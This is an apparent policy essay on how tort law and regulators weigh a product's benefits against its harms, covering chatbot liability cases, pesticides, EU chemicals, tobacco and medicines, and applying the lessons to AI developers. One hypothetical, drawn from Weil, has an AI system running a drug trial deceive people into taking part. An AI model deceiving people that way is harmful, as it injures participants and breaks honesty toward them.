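The new harm that a design change would cause can be decisive. Tobriner cites an earlier case about a car whose fuel tank exploded in a crash. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but made other, more common crashes worse.

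This rule gives American manufacturers more freedom than the gross disproportion test gives British employers, since that test can require a safeguard that costs more than it is worth. New Jersey Courts add that a design isn't defective just because another is better on balance, since several designs of a product can be reasonably safe.

### A chatbot without an available safeguard

Suppose a chatbot is worth $2 billion a year to its users and causes $90 million a year in harm, mostly to people in distress. The developer could have added a safeguard that recognises when a conversation about self-harm is becoming dangerous and connects the user with a person. It would sometimes interrupt a novelist or a nurse by mistake. The table compares this safeguard with two cruder changes, using invented figures.

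| Change | Cost to the developer | Usefulness lost | Harm prevented, minus new harm | Is the chatbot defective without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise dangerous conversations | $10 million | $15 million | $60 million | Probably |
| Refuse to discuss mental health at all | $5 million | $300 million | $20 million | No |
| Withdraw the chatbot | None | $2 billion | $90 million | No |

A plaintiff would propose the first change. The developer could truthfully reply that its chatbot does more than twenty times as much good as harm, but users would keep more than 99% of that good if the developer added the safeguard. The $2 billion matters only if the alternative is no chatbot, which courts rarely consider.

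Users' gains still protect the developer from liability for not making the second change, which would make the product worth $300 million less to users. The change would also prevent less harm than the first, because some people in distress would lose a source of help.

The evidence developers usually give of benefits to users would be of little use in this lawsuit, because a count of users or an estimate of hours saved doesn't measure the $15 million. The developer could measure it by switching the safeguard on for a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half finish what they came to do.

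The plaintiff also has to show that the lack of the safeguard caused the injury. If the safeguard would not have recognised the conversation that led to the injury, its absence did not cause the harm, however many other people it would have protected.

### When a product's total usefulness counts

Gary O'Brien dived into an above-ground pool with four-foot walls in a New Jersey garden. His hands slid apart on the slippery vinyl bottom and he hit his head. His own expert knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything but vinyl. Pollock held that the jury could still find the pool defective if its dangers outweighed its usefulness. He distinguished products that fill a critical need from luxuries, and thought a few products were so dangerous and so little use that the manufacturer should pay for the harm even if nobody could make them safer.

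In that case, the pool's total usefulness counted against the manufacturer because a garden pool is a luxury. But few courts have wanted to judge whether whole kinds of product are worth having. New Jersey Courts recount that by the mid-1980s there was concern that large awards would hinder new products. The state's legislature then gave manufacturers a complete defence if no practical alternative existed, except for extremely dangerous products with little or no usefulness. The Restatement's comments also reject liability for above-ground pools as a category, but they leave open the possibility of liability for a "manifestly unreasonable" design, such as an exploding cigar.

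A general-purpose AI model has far too many uses for this exception to apply. The exception might apply to a system sold mainly for writing malicious software or making fake nude pictures of real people.

A product's total usefulness helps the manufacturer when nobody knows how to make the product safe. Comment k to section 402A of the previous version of the Restatement covers such products. Its main example is the early rabies vaccine, which sometimes caused serious injury but prevented a disease that was almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and gives a proper warning. California's Supreme Court extended this protection to all prescription drugs in 1988, while courts in many other states decide drug by drug.

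The current Restatement has a more generous rule for prescription drugs and medical devices. Under section 6(c), a drug's design is defective only if reasonable doctors who knew its risks and benefits would not prescribe it to any class of patients, so benefit to one group is enough. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects when pregnant women take it, but it also treats a painful complication of leprosy. Its design is therefore not defective, and it is up to doctors to keep it from pregnant patients, though the manufacturer can still be liable for a poor warning. The rule is controversial. Nebraska's Supreme Court rejected it in 2000, partly because it could protect a drug that was needlessly dangerous to most of the people who took it.

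An AI developer might argue that its model is similar, because nobody knows how to make a very capable model completely safe and its benefits may be large. But comment k covers only dangers that nobody can remove, so it would not excuse a developer that left out a filter it already had. A warning also does not protect a bystander who never sees it.

Section 6(c) depends on a doctor deciding which patients get the drug, whereas most chatbots are open to anyone with an account. Anthropic's vetting of organisations for Mythos 5.2 is closer to a prescription. A developer that vets customers this way could reasonably say that the benefit to one class of customers justifies supplying that class, but not supplying everyone.

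### Benefits to people other than the victim

Courts may count benefits to third parties when they decide whether a company did anything wrong, but they mostly ignore them when they decide how much it owes. In a New Hampshire case from 1940, a telephone customer sued a company over a loud noise on the line. The noise came from a precaution that protected bystanders from electrocution, so the court held the company was not negligent and owed nothing. If the company had been negligent, it would probably have had to pay for the customer's whole injury, with no deduction for protecting bystanders.

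Porat and Posner (2014) describe this case in *Offsetting Benefits*. They also consider a drug with unexpected side effects that harm some patients and help others. They think a court would be unlikely to reduce the harmed patients' damages to reflect the other patients' gains.

Section 920 of the older Restatement reduces a victim's damages if the wrongful act also benefited the same interest of the victim that it harmed. In 2013 a Florida court allowed such a deduction in the case of a patient who took a drug to prevent bone fractures and suffered damage to her jaw. Bexis (2019), who writes on a blog for lawyers defending drug companies, found only two cases that had directly considered the rule for prescription products, and both applied it. If a chatbot had eased a user's anxiety for a year before making it much worse, a court might subtract the value of that earlier relief from the damages,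 but it would not subtract the good that the chatbot did for other users.

Porat and Posner start from the position that it is a mistake not to deduct benefits to others from damages. If an act harms one person by 100 and benefits another by 80, society loses only 20, so a company that has to pay 100 will avoid some acts that do more good than harm. They suggest that the wrongdoer should pay 20, or pay 100 and recover 80 from the person who benefited. But they conclude that courts are usually right to refuse the deduction, and three of their reasons apply closely to AI.

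The benefit might have occurred without the wrongful act. In one example, a driver speeds to hospital with a sick passenger and injures a pedestrian. If an ambulance would have come anyway, the driver added no benefit and deserves no credit. The same is true of a developer whose customers would otherwise have used a rival's model.

A deduction can also remove the reason to be careful. Suppose the driver can choose between two equally fast routes, and the passenger gains $80 on either. The route past a crowd causes an expected $50 of harm, and the other causes none. If the driver may subtract the passenger's gain from the damages, the driver owes nothing on either route and has no reason to avoid the crowd. A developer that could subtract all its users' gains would have just as little reason to add a filter that reduced harm without reducing those gains.

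Finally, benefits are often hard to measure. A court that accepted a generous estimate would let the company off too lightly.

The case for credit is better when the same choice causes both the benefit and the harm. *Offsetting Risks* (Porat 2007) describes a negligent choice that increases one risk by 500 and reduces another by 400. The net risk is 100, but the person who made the choice can be liable for the full 500. An AI developer might make a similar choice by loosening a filter so that its model answers questions about overdoses more fully. Some people would get help in time, and others would misuse the information. The case for that change can include the people it would save, but not the time the model saves programmers, which doesn't depend on the filter.

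### Does full liability discourage useful products?

The wider argument for credit is that a developer receives only part of the good its model does, so if it has to pay for all of the harm, it may not sell a model that is worthwhile overall. *Two Models of Tort (and Takings)* points out that benefits nobody pays for distort decisions just as much as harms nobody pays for, yet the law does far less to let people recover the value of benefits they confer on others. The legal scholars Israel Gilead and Michael Green use this imbalance to justify some of the limits courts set on liability for remote consequences. They argue that if a company can't collect all the benefits of its activity, making it pay for every distant harm would deter it too much.

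The hospital in the earlier example gains $3 million a year after paying a $2 million fee, and the developer keeps $1.5 million of that fee. Suppose this use of the model also causes $2 million a year in expected harm to other people. The public is still $2.5 million a year better off, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would lose $500,000 a year.

The developer can solve this problem by raising its fee to $3 million. It then makes $500,000 after paying for the harm, and the hospital still gains $2 million. If a safer rival can offer a better deal, the hospital will switch, and the public should want it to. Porat and Posner make the same point about a landowner who builds a noisy park. If she charges for admission, she can weigh her neighbours' complaints against her income, and a court doesn't need to give her credit for the visitors' enjoyment.

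Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, made a related objection to a proposal that doctors should pay less than full damages because medicine does so much good. Hylton argued that most patients know they gain more than they pay, so the market already takes those gains into account. In this view, only benefits that the market misses could justify reducing a company's liability, not benefits to paying customers. Hylton also thinks the law already reflects those missed benefits, because courts mostly apply negligence where the benefits and harms that the market misses are roughly in balance, and strict liability where the harms are much larger.

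Some of AI's benefits are hard to charge for. A developer that gives away a model's weights earns little from the people who use them, and nothing from the patients whose care improves. The developer of a free chatbot could start charging or show advertisements, but many users would leave. The surveys of how much money Americans would accept to give up AI suggest that users value it at far more than they pay. This gap exists partly because developers compete on price and partly because they can't charge each user what AI is worth to that user.

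In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that AI may produce benefits its developers aren't paid for, but thinks that excusing them from paying for harm is a bad way to reward them. A discount on liability is worth most to the developer that does the most damage, whether or not its model is unusually useful. Governments can instead use grants, tax credits and prizes to support the kinds of AI that do the most unpaid good. A prize for a malaria vaccine would be the same for a careful developer as for a careless one, and a developer that produced the vaccine safely would keep all of the money.

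Weil's reply depends on governments paying for the right things. If they don't, full liability could still prevent some worthwhile releases. A discount on liability might help in those cases, but a court would first have to know the size of the benefits the developer wasn't paid for.

### Paying for harm instead of proving benefits

American courts call the rules on defective products "strict liability", but a plaintiff in a design case still has to show that something was wrong with the design. A stronger form of strict liability applies to a few unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If rubble from a blast hits a neighbour, the company responsible has to pay, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Weil would treat the development of frontier AI similarly.

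Strict liability removes the need to check a developer's claims about benefits. Suppose a developer claims that its model is worth $10 billion a year to customers and admits that it causes $1 billion a year in expected harm. Under a balancing rule, someone has to check the $10 billion figure, and an exaggeration might persuade a regulator. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay for the harm. If customers pay enough for it to make $4 billion a year before damages, it can cover the harm and still make $3 billion. If the claim is inflated and it makes only $500 million before damages, it loses $500 million a year by selling the model.

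A developer that must pay for the harm it causes also has a reason to add safeguards without being told to. A filter that costs $20 million and prevents $300 million of harm would save the developer $280 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if a court finds that it failed to take reasonable care. Weil argues that this encourages developers to follow established safety practices but gives them little reason to invent better ones.

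However, benefits to users could still matter when a court decides whether strict liability applies. The older Restatement listed an activity's value to the community among the factors for deciding whether it was abnormally dangerous. The newer one omits that factor but excludes activities in common use from the category. A developer could argue that AI is in common use because more than a billion people use it. A plaintiff could answer that only a few companies train frontier models.

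van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect highly capable models to bring major benefits to society, and they worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil's answer is that it would discourage a release only if the risks were greater than the expected benefits. That is true only to the extent that the developer can collect the benefits.

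The more serious weakness is that a company can't pay for all the damage from a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, releasing a model early gave customers an extra $1 billion but carried $2.5 billion of expected harm from a possible $10 trillion disaster. A company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation when it listed its shares, could pay at most 15% of the damage, so it would count only $375 million of the $2.5 billion in expected harm. If it could collect most of the customers' $1 billion, it would release the model, even though waiting would be better for the public.

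Weil proposes charging for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 in harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is $2 billion in expected harm. It therefore awards each of the 100 people $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

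Current law would make this scheme very difficult to carry out. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The US Supreme Court has said that they should rarely be ten or more times the ordinary damages, and in Weil's example they are 200 times as large. Weil thinks that courts or legislatures could change these rules, but he concedes that the scheme would not work well if smaller accidents are unlikely to precede catastrophes. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. An insurer would then have to judge the risk before release, and would have no reason to accept the model's benefits as a substitute for safety.

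Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers lawsuits inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some ways harmful. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and a company that expects to be sued may prefer not to look for evidence that a plaintiff could use. Ramakrishnan concludes that government institutions or neutral experts need powers to investigate and reduce the risks in advance. Strict liability weakens the incentive not to look, because the developer has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger, but some of that incentive remains if punitive damages depend on what the developer knew.

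### Chatbots in court

Developers have argued that product liability law doesn't apply to chatbots because they are a service or a form of speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, died by suicide. In an early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the app's risks against its usefulness.

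Character Technologies came close to relying on benefits to other users when it argued that holding it liable would violate their constitutional right to receive speech. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company's argument differs from a claim of benefit because a right to receive speech doesn't depend on how much good the speech does.

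*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to the textbook test because the plaintiffs argued that a reasonable alternative design was available. The parents of a 16-year-old filed the suit in San Francisco in August 2025, after his suicide. They alleged that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT end conversations about self-harm, much as it already refused requests for copyrighted text. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that the boy had misused it.

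Because the case is in California, *Barker* sets the burden of proof. If the parents show that the design caused their son's death, OpenAI would have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. It could fairly point to people in distress who would lose a helpful conversation if ChatGPT ended such chats automatically. ChatGPT's benefits to programmers and accountants would be irrelevant, since they would keep those benefits even if it did.

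Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify them as products and let people sue developers in federal court for harm the systems cause.

The European Union's new *Product Liability Directive* (2024/2853) expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale by then stay under the older rules, which left unclear whether they covered software. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

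An injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, but must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court may presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult. The directive's list of relevant circumstances includes a product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning after sale and the needs of the people it is meant for, but not its benefits to other users. According to the directive's preamble, people are entitled to expect particularly high safety from life-sustaining medical devices because a failure would do so much damage, which suggests that a very useful product may have to meet a higher standard.

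## How do regulators credit benefits to an applicant's customers?

Courts usually consider a product's benefits after it has injured someone, but in some industries a regulator considers them when a firm seeks permission to sell. Regulators of pesticides, chemicals, tobacco and medicines all give applicants some credit for what customers gain. Most want evidence about a particular use, and some give no credit for a gain that customers could get from a safer product. American regulators of industrial chemicals must decide whether the risk is unreasonable before they consider benefits.

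### Pesticides: growers' gains and neighbours' losses

No firm may sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA has registered it. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the EPA has to decide whether the product's risks are unreasonable by weighing the economic, social and environmental drawbacks of its use against the benefits. Most of the benefits go to growers, who spend less on weeding or lose less of their harvest, while much of the harm can fall on people who live or farm nearby.

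The applicant must show that its product meets the test, but often doesn't have to prove much of a benefit. The EPA can waive proof that a pesticide works, and does so for most farm products. It also isn't allowed to refuse a pesticide on the grounds that farmers could manage without it. A firm can therefore register a tenth weedkiller that does the same job as nine others, provided the risks are reasonable. The EPA examines benefits more closely when the risks are disputed, as it did with neonicotinoid seed treatments.

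Growers' gains count for much less when a pesticide could harm people who eat the crop. Since 1996 the EPA has had to find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" from residues on food, and with narrow exceptions it can't relax that standard to account for a pesticide's usefulness. American law therefore weighs growers' gains against damage to a neighbour's field, but applies something close to a fixed safety threshold to food.

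The best-known recent test of the balancing rule concerned dicamba, a weedkiller that tends to vaporise and drift, sometimes a mile or more. Monsanto developed soybeans and cotton that could survive it, so farmers could spray it during the growing season. In 2016 the EPA approved this use for two years, expecting restrictions on the label to eliminate drift. In 2017, drift damaged about 3.6 million acres of other soybeans, roughly 4% of the American crop. The EPA added restrictions and in October 2018 extended the approval for two more years. Farming and environmental groups sued.

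In *National Family Farm Coalition v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, a federal appeals court cancelled the EPA's approval of the weedkiller dicamba (Fletcher, 2020). The court did not dispute the EPA's findings that dicamba gave growers another way to kill stubborn weeds and could slow the spread of resistance to other weedkillers, and there was ample evidence for both. The EPA had rejected two other benefits that the manufacturers claimed, because it did not find enough evidence that dicamba protected harvests better than other methods or was crucial to farming with less ploughing.

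The approval failed because of how the EPA had assessed the harms. It had used Monsanto's forecast that farmers would plant 40 million acres of resistant soybeans in 2018, although by the end of that season it had evidence of up to 50 million. It suggested that the reported damage might have been exaggerated, though it could cite only Monsanto for that view, and it declined to estimate the damage.

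Fletcher also listed three costs that the EPA had left out entirely:

- Many farmers would break the rules on the label, which ran to 40 pages. Two Purdue University scientists calculated that at one place in Indiana, the weather had allowed only 47 hours of legal spraying in the whole of June 2018, and the EPA then made the rules stricter.
- Monsanto's resistant soybeans could gain a near-monopoly, because farmers were buying them to protect themselves from their neighbours' spray.
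- Dicamba was turning neighbours against each other. In 2016 a farmer in Arkansas was shot dead in an argument over the damage.

Defensive buying can make sales a misleading measure of benefits. Suppose a farmer used to make $100 an acre from ordinary soybeans. Dicamba drift cuts that to $60, so the farmer switches to resistant seed and makes $90. A survey of customers would record a gain of $30 an acre, though the farmer makes $10 less than before anyone sprayed dicamba. A hospital may be in a similar position if it buys an AI model to find flaws in its software because attackers now have the same model.

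Much of the harm from dicamba was probably avoidable. In 2018 Minnesota banned spraying after 20 June and on days hotter than 85 degrees Fahrenheit, and complaints there fell from 250 to 29. In Illinois, which added no restrictions of its own that year, complaints rose from 245 to 330. Minnesota growers could still spray early in the season, so they kept part of the benefit, apparently with much less harm.

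The EPA and Monsanto asked the court to leave the approval in force while the EPA corrected its analysis, because growers had already bought seed and weedkiller for 2020. The court accepted that these growers were in difficulty through no fault of their own, and that this was a reason to hesitate. It still cancelled the approval, in the middle of the growing season, because the EPA had not adequately assessed the risks.

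The EPA approved dicamba again later that year, and a second court struck down that approval in 2024 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Trump Administration Sued for Records Detailing Role of Former Industry Lobbyists*, 2026). In February 2026 the EPA approved it for two more growing seasons with some restrictions (Hickman, *Analysis-Pesticide makers stack wins against US environmental, public health groups*, 2026). The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that has sued over dicamba, later published records of how the EPA chose the restrictions. According to its account, *Trump EPA Encouraged Dicamba-Maker Bayer to Recommend How Its Controversial, Drift-Prone Pesticide* (2026), the EPA offered Bayer, Monsanto's new owner, a range of options, and the final restrictions closely resembled the ones Bayer picked. A manufacturer may well know which restrictions farmers can follow,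 but it also has a reason to prefer those that reduce its sales least.

### Chemicals: a supplier applies for its customers

Under the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, some chemicals that cause cancer or other serious harm are "substances of very high concern". Once such a substance is on the authorisation list and a set date has passed, a firm needs authorisation to use it. If the applicant can't show that the risk is adequately controlled, it has to prove that the socio-economic benefits of the use outweigh the risk to health and the environment, and that there is no suitable alternative.

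Under the second condition, a firm cannot rely on large benefits alone. If a safer coating would protect an aircraft part just as well, airlines and passengers would have the same benefit without the dangerous coating. In effect, the applicant gets credit only for benefits beyond those a safer alternative would provide.

Benefits to customers, workers and the public can count, as well as the applicant's own profits. But to correct for displacement, the committee of economists that advises on applications normally counts lost profits for only a few years, reasoning that other firms or new investments would replace them after that.

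REACH also allows "upstream" applications, in which a manufacturer or importer applies for an authorisation that also covers the firms that buy the substance from it, if they meet the conditions. This saves thousands of small workshops from applying themselves, which few could afford. However, the supplier may not know how each customer uses the substance, how much of it workers there breathe in, or whether an alternative would work for that customer. An AI developer that sells access to other businesses often has the same problem.

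The EU's courts have dealt with this problem twice. The earlier case concerned lead chromates, toxic pigments used in yellow and red paint. Sweden challenged the European Commission's decision to authorise them. In 2021 the Court of Justice upheld a ruling against the Commission for failing to verify the applicant's claim that the various users lacked alternatives (summary reproduced in VATupdate, 2021).

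The second case concerned chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that platers use to make surfaces hard or rust-resistant. In December 2020 the Commission authorised a group of suppliers led by Chemservice to sell it for several broad uses, including surface treatment in "various industry sectors" such as cars, architecture and general engineering. The European Parliament sued, and on 20 April 2023 the Court annulled most of the authorisation.

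According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21 (European Parliament vs. Commission)* (2025), applicants must now describe each use precisely enough for someone to check whether an alternative exists, leaving no more than negligible uncertainty. Their measurements of workers' exposure must represent all the sites the application covers. They must also justify both the function they need and how well the substance has to perform it. For example, a maker of bathroom taps might need a shiny surface, but not one durable enough for an aircraft.

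The Commission lets applicants assess products in groups rather than one by one, provided the products in a group need the same functions at the same level of performance and an inspector could tell which group a product belongs to. An applicant that argues its customers would reject an alternative must show more than a preference for the old product. It needs solid evidence that the customers could not accept lower performance, even after it had tried to explain why the substance needed replacing.

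The Court kept the annulled authorisation in force for a year so that the Commission could replace it, but the Commission missed the deadline. From April 2024 customers could continue under a transitional rule until there was a new decision. The authorisation's safety and monitoring conditions no longer bound them, so workers lost some of their legal protection. Customers therefore kept the benefit even though the applicants had failed to prove their case. A demanding standard of proof does little good if the product can stay on sale while the applicant tries to meet it.

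### Judging the risk first

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA considers risk and benefit in separate steps. Since Congress amended the act in 2016, the EPA has had to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". The same rule applies when it reviews a new chemical before a firm starts to make it.

If the EPA finds that an existing chemical's risk is unreasonable, it has to restrict the chemical enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. It considers the benefits of each use, the cost of possible restrictions and the available substitutes only after making that finding. It can also grant a temporary exemption, for instance for a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative.

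In 1989 the EPA banned most products that contained asbestos. An appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, largely because the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. For the next 25 years, the EPA made little use of its power to ban existing chemicals.

The EPA tried again under the amended act. Some American chlorine plants still used asbestos filters, and water companies need chlorine to disinfect drinking water. The EPA found the risk to workers unreasonable without considering the water supply, but it considered chlorine's benefits when deciding how quickly the ban would take effect. When it banned this use in 2024, it gave the plants at least five years to convert. A company with three plants to convert had up to twelve years for the last one.

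This order limits the damage an inflated benefit claim can do. A manufacturer that exaggerates what its customers would lose may win a longer deadline or an exemption, but the finding that its product is too dangerous stays on record. Benefits can still influence where officials set the limit, as they do in Britain. The EPA's benchmarks, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer for workers, probably reflect some idea of what industry could achieve.

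Anthropic's risk reports use a similar order, rating risks before judging benefits. But the rating scale has no level at which the company must call a risk unreasonable and reduce it. Under a rule like the EPA's, Anthropic would have to state whether a model's risk was acceptable before any benefits were counted. If it wasn't, customers' gains could affect who got access and how soon the company had to add safeguards, but not the finding.

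### Tobacco: smokers who switch and teenagers who start

A firm that wants to sell a new tobacco product in the United States must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) explains that the FDA has to consider the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco. The agency looks at how likely current users are to stop and how likely other people are to start.

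E-cigarettes count as tobacco products, and they can benefit smokers. Limited tests have found far lower levels of toxins in some of them than in cigarettes, so a smoker who switches completely may well become healthier. But sweet flavours attract teenagers, many of whom would not otherwise use nicotine. Because the legal test is about health, regulators give the manufacturer no credit for a customer's enjoyment of a mango flavour unless it helps the customer stop smoking.

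The FDA has usually asked whether a flavoured e-cigarette helps smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one, which teenagers mostly avoid. In simplified form, the flavour is worth allowing if

*extra smokers who switch × health gain for each > extra young people who start × health loss for each.*

Suppose that every smoker who switches gains three years of healthy life and every young person who starts loses one. The figures are invented.

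| | Tobacco flavour | Fruit flavour | Added by the fruit flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers who switch | 98,000 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Young people who start | 5,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Years of healthy life gained | 294,000 | 300,000 | 6,000 |
| Years of healthy life lost | 5,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |

Judged alone, the fruit flavour does fifteen times as much good as harm. But smokers could get nearly all of that good from the tobacco flavour, and compared with that, the fruit flavour adds more harm than good.

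Applicants disputed how much evidence the FDA could demand. Before the September 2020 deadline, the agency had told them it did not expect long-term studies but would want valid scientific evidence. It then received applications for more than six million products. In July 2021 an internal memo advised that an application would probably fail without a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time. A second memo in August allowed other studies if they reliably compared how many users of flavoured and tobacco-flavoured products switched from cigarettes or smoked fewer of them.

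In September 2021 the FDA refused applications from two small companies that made e-cigarette liquids with names such as "Iced Pineapple Express", because they had not provided strong enough evidence of an added benefit. The FDA did not evaluate their plans to keep the products from teenagers, because it had not seen such plans work. The companies sued, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FDA had changed its requirements after they had applied.

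In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (April 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed most of that ruling. It found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance, and held that the FDA could work out the details of its standard as it decided cases. It asked the lower court to reconsider whether ignoring the marketing plans had been a harmless mistake. Under the decision, a regulator may refuse an applicant that can't show its product adds enough benefit, even if the regulator never specified the exact study it wanted. The justices did not decide whether fruit flavours help smokers.

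The FDA (2026) has since accepted effective age checks as an additional way for a flavoured product to meet the public health standard. In May 2026 it authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by a company called Glas. Users have to prove their age with an official identity document and pair the device with a phone, and it stops working if they separate the two. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that Glas's fruit flavours were not significantly better than its tobacco flavour at helping smokers switch. The FDA explained in a memo that they didn't have to be, because young people were unlikely to use them.

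The reasoning is sound if the lock works, since a product that harms hardly anyone new needs little extra benefit to justify it. But it makes the decision depend on the lock, and the FDA gave outsiders little to check. Its six-page memo did not state how many smokers Glas had studied. Perrone notes that the FDA's document on Juul's menthol e-cigarettes was more than 90 pages long and covered research on 50,000 people.

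The FDA's demand for an added benefit is also in legal doubt. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured products amounted to a general rule, and that the agency should have sought public comment first (Law360, *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*). The decision overturned refusals for more than 1.2 million products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The FDA can adopt the standard again through the proper procedure. Meanwhile, doctors and parents are suing over an FDA policy that they say lets e-cigarettes onto the market without the required review (Law360, *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*).

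### Medicines: benefit for a stated use

The FDA requires drug companies to provide the most direct evidence of benefit. Since 1962, a company has had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug works for the use stated on the label. A company that tests a drug only for migraine gets credit only for the drug's effect on migraine. Doctors may prescribe it for back pain, but the company can't count that benefit in its application or advertise the drug for that use.

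The test for medicines is in one respect more generous than the one for flavoured e-cigarettes, because a company does not generally have to show that its drug works better than existing drugs. Many trials compare a drug with a placebo. But the FDA does consider what other treatments patients have when it judges whether a drug's risks are acceptable. For example, it will tolerate worse side effects from the only treatment for a fatal cancer than from another pill for hay fever.

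The FDA has traditionally asked whether a drug is good for the people who take it. Opioid painkillers showed the limits of that approach, because the same prescription can relieve a patient's pain after surgery and kill a teenager who finds the leftover pills. In 2016 the FDA asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for advice. Their report, *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017), recommended that the FDA also count harm to people other than the patient when it makes decisions on opioids.

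The Academies' list of effects included harm to the patient's household and community, the diversion of pills to people without a prescription, and the effects on the illegal drug market. It also included people moving from pills to heroin, and the spread of infections such as HIV when they inject it. Pain relief and a better ability to work or look after oneself still counted as benefits. The Academies asked for a fuller account of the harm, and did not suggest that the FDA ignore the patient's gain.

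The FDA had already applied this reasoning to one drug. Endo Pharmaceuticals had reformulated its painkiller Opana ER to make the tablets harder to crush and snort. Some people injected them instead, and shared needles led to a serious outbreak of HIV in rural Indiana. Patients who took Opana ER as prescribed were getting as much relief as before, but the FDA concluded that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. In June 2017, a month before the Academies published their report, it asked Endo to stop selling the drug, and Endo agreed. It was the first time the FDA had tried to remove an opioid painkiller from sale because of the public health consequences of abuse.

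Harm from stolen drugs is difficult to predict because a trial follows patients who have agreed to take the drug and can't show who will steal it. Regulators can respond by restricting where people can get the drug. In 2018 the FDA approved Dsuvia, a very strong opioid tablet that the US military wanted for wounded soldiers, but only for use in hospitals and other supervised settings. This allowed wounded soldiers and surgical patients to benefit without letting anyone take the tablets home.

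### The regimes compared

| | Legal test | Who must prove it | Whose benefit counts | What regulators compare the product with | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides (US) | No unreasonable risk, after counting costs and benefits | The applicant, though often without proof that the product works | Mainly growers; very little for risks from food | Other ways to control the pest, when the EPA studies benefits | Dicamba: benefits accepted, but approval cancelled because of missing costs |
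| Chemicals of very high concern (EU) | Benefits outweigh the risk, and no suitable alternative exists | The applicant, which may be its customers' supplier | Customers, workers, the applicant and the public | Any suitable alternative | Chromium trioxide: uses too broad to check |
| Industrial chemicals (US) | No unreasonable risk, whatever the benefits | The EPA, for chemicals already in use | Users and the public, but only when the EPA chooses restrictions | Substitutes, when it chooses restrictions | Asbestos: chlorine plants got extra time |
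| Tobacco (US) | Appropriate for the protection of public health | The applicant | Smokers who switch or stop; health gains only | For flavoured e-cigarettes, usually the tobacco flavour | *Wages and White Lion*: not enough evidence of added benefit |
| Medicines (US) | Safe and effective for the stated use | The applicant | Patients with the stated condition | Often a placebo | Opana ER: harm to others outweighed patients' relief |

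### What carries over to a general-purpose model

All of these systems depend on someone describing the use. A general-purpose AI model has too many uses to list, and customers will find more after its release. Anthropic's references to health care, education and the life sciences are about as broad as the "various industry sectors" in the chromium case, and would probably fail the same test.

A developer could still list the uses that need the dangerous part of a model. Suppose customers gain $10 billion a year from a model, and $9.7 billion of that comes from work they could do just as well with its biology filters on. The filtered version is then the baseline, like the tobacco-flavoured e-cigarette, and only the remaining $0.3 billion can help justify loosening the filters. That gain might go to a few hundred laboratories that design vaccines or study toxins. The developer could group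 them by the kind of answer they need, as the European Commission allows for metal parts, and explain why the filtered model isn't good enough for each group.

Counting everyone a product affects is also easy to apply to AI. Tobacco officials consider a new flavour's effects on teenagers who never asked for it, and the Academies wanted the FDA to include a patient's family and neighbours. An AI developer that counts benefits to people who never use its model, such as patients who may one day get a new medicine, should be as willing to count harm to such people.

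Restrictions on access deserve credit only if they work. The EPA assumed that farmers would follow a label that many of them found nearly impossible to obey, whereas the FDA relied on a lock that disables the device. A developer's terms of use are like the label, and its filters and identity checks are more like the lock. Filters can also fail, as Anthropic learned when it found that its biology filters did not cover its contractors' platforms.

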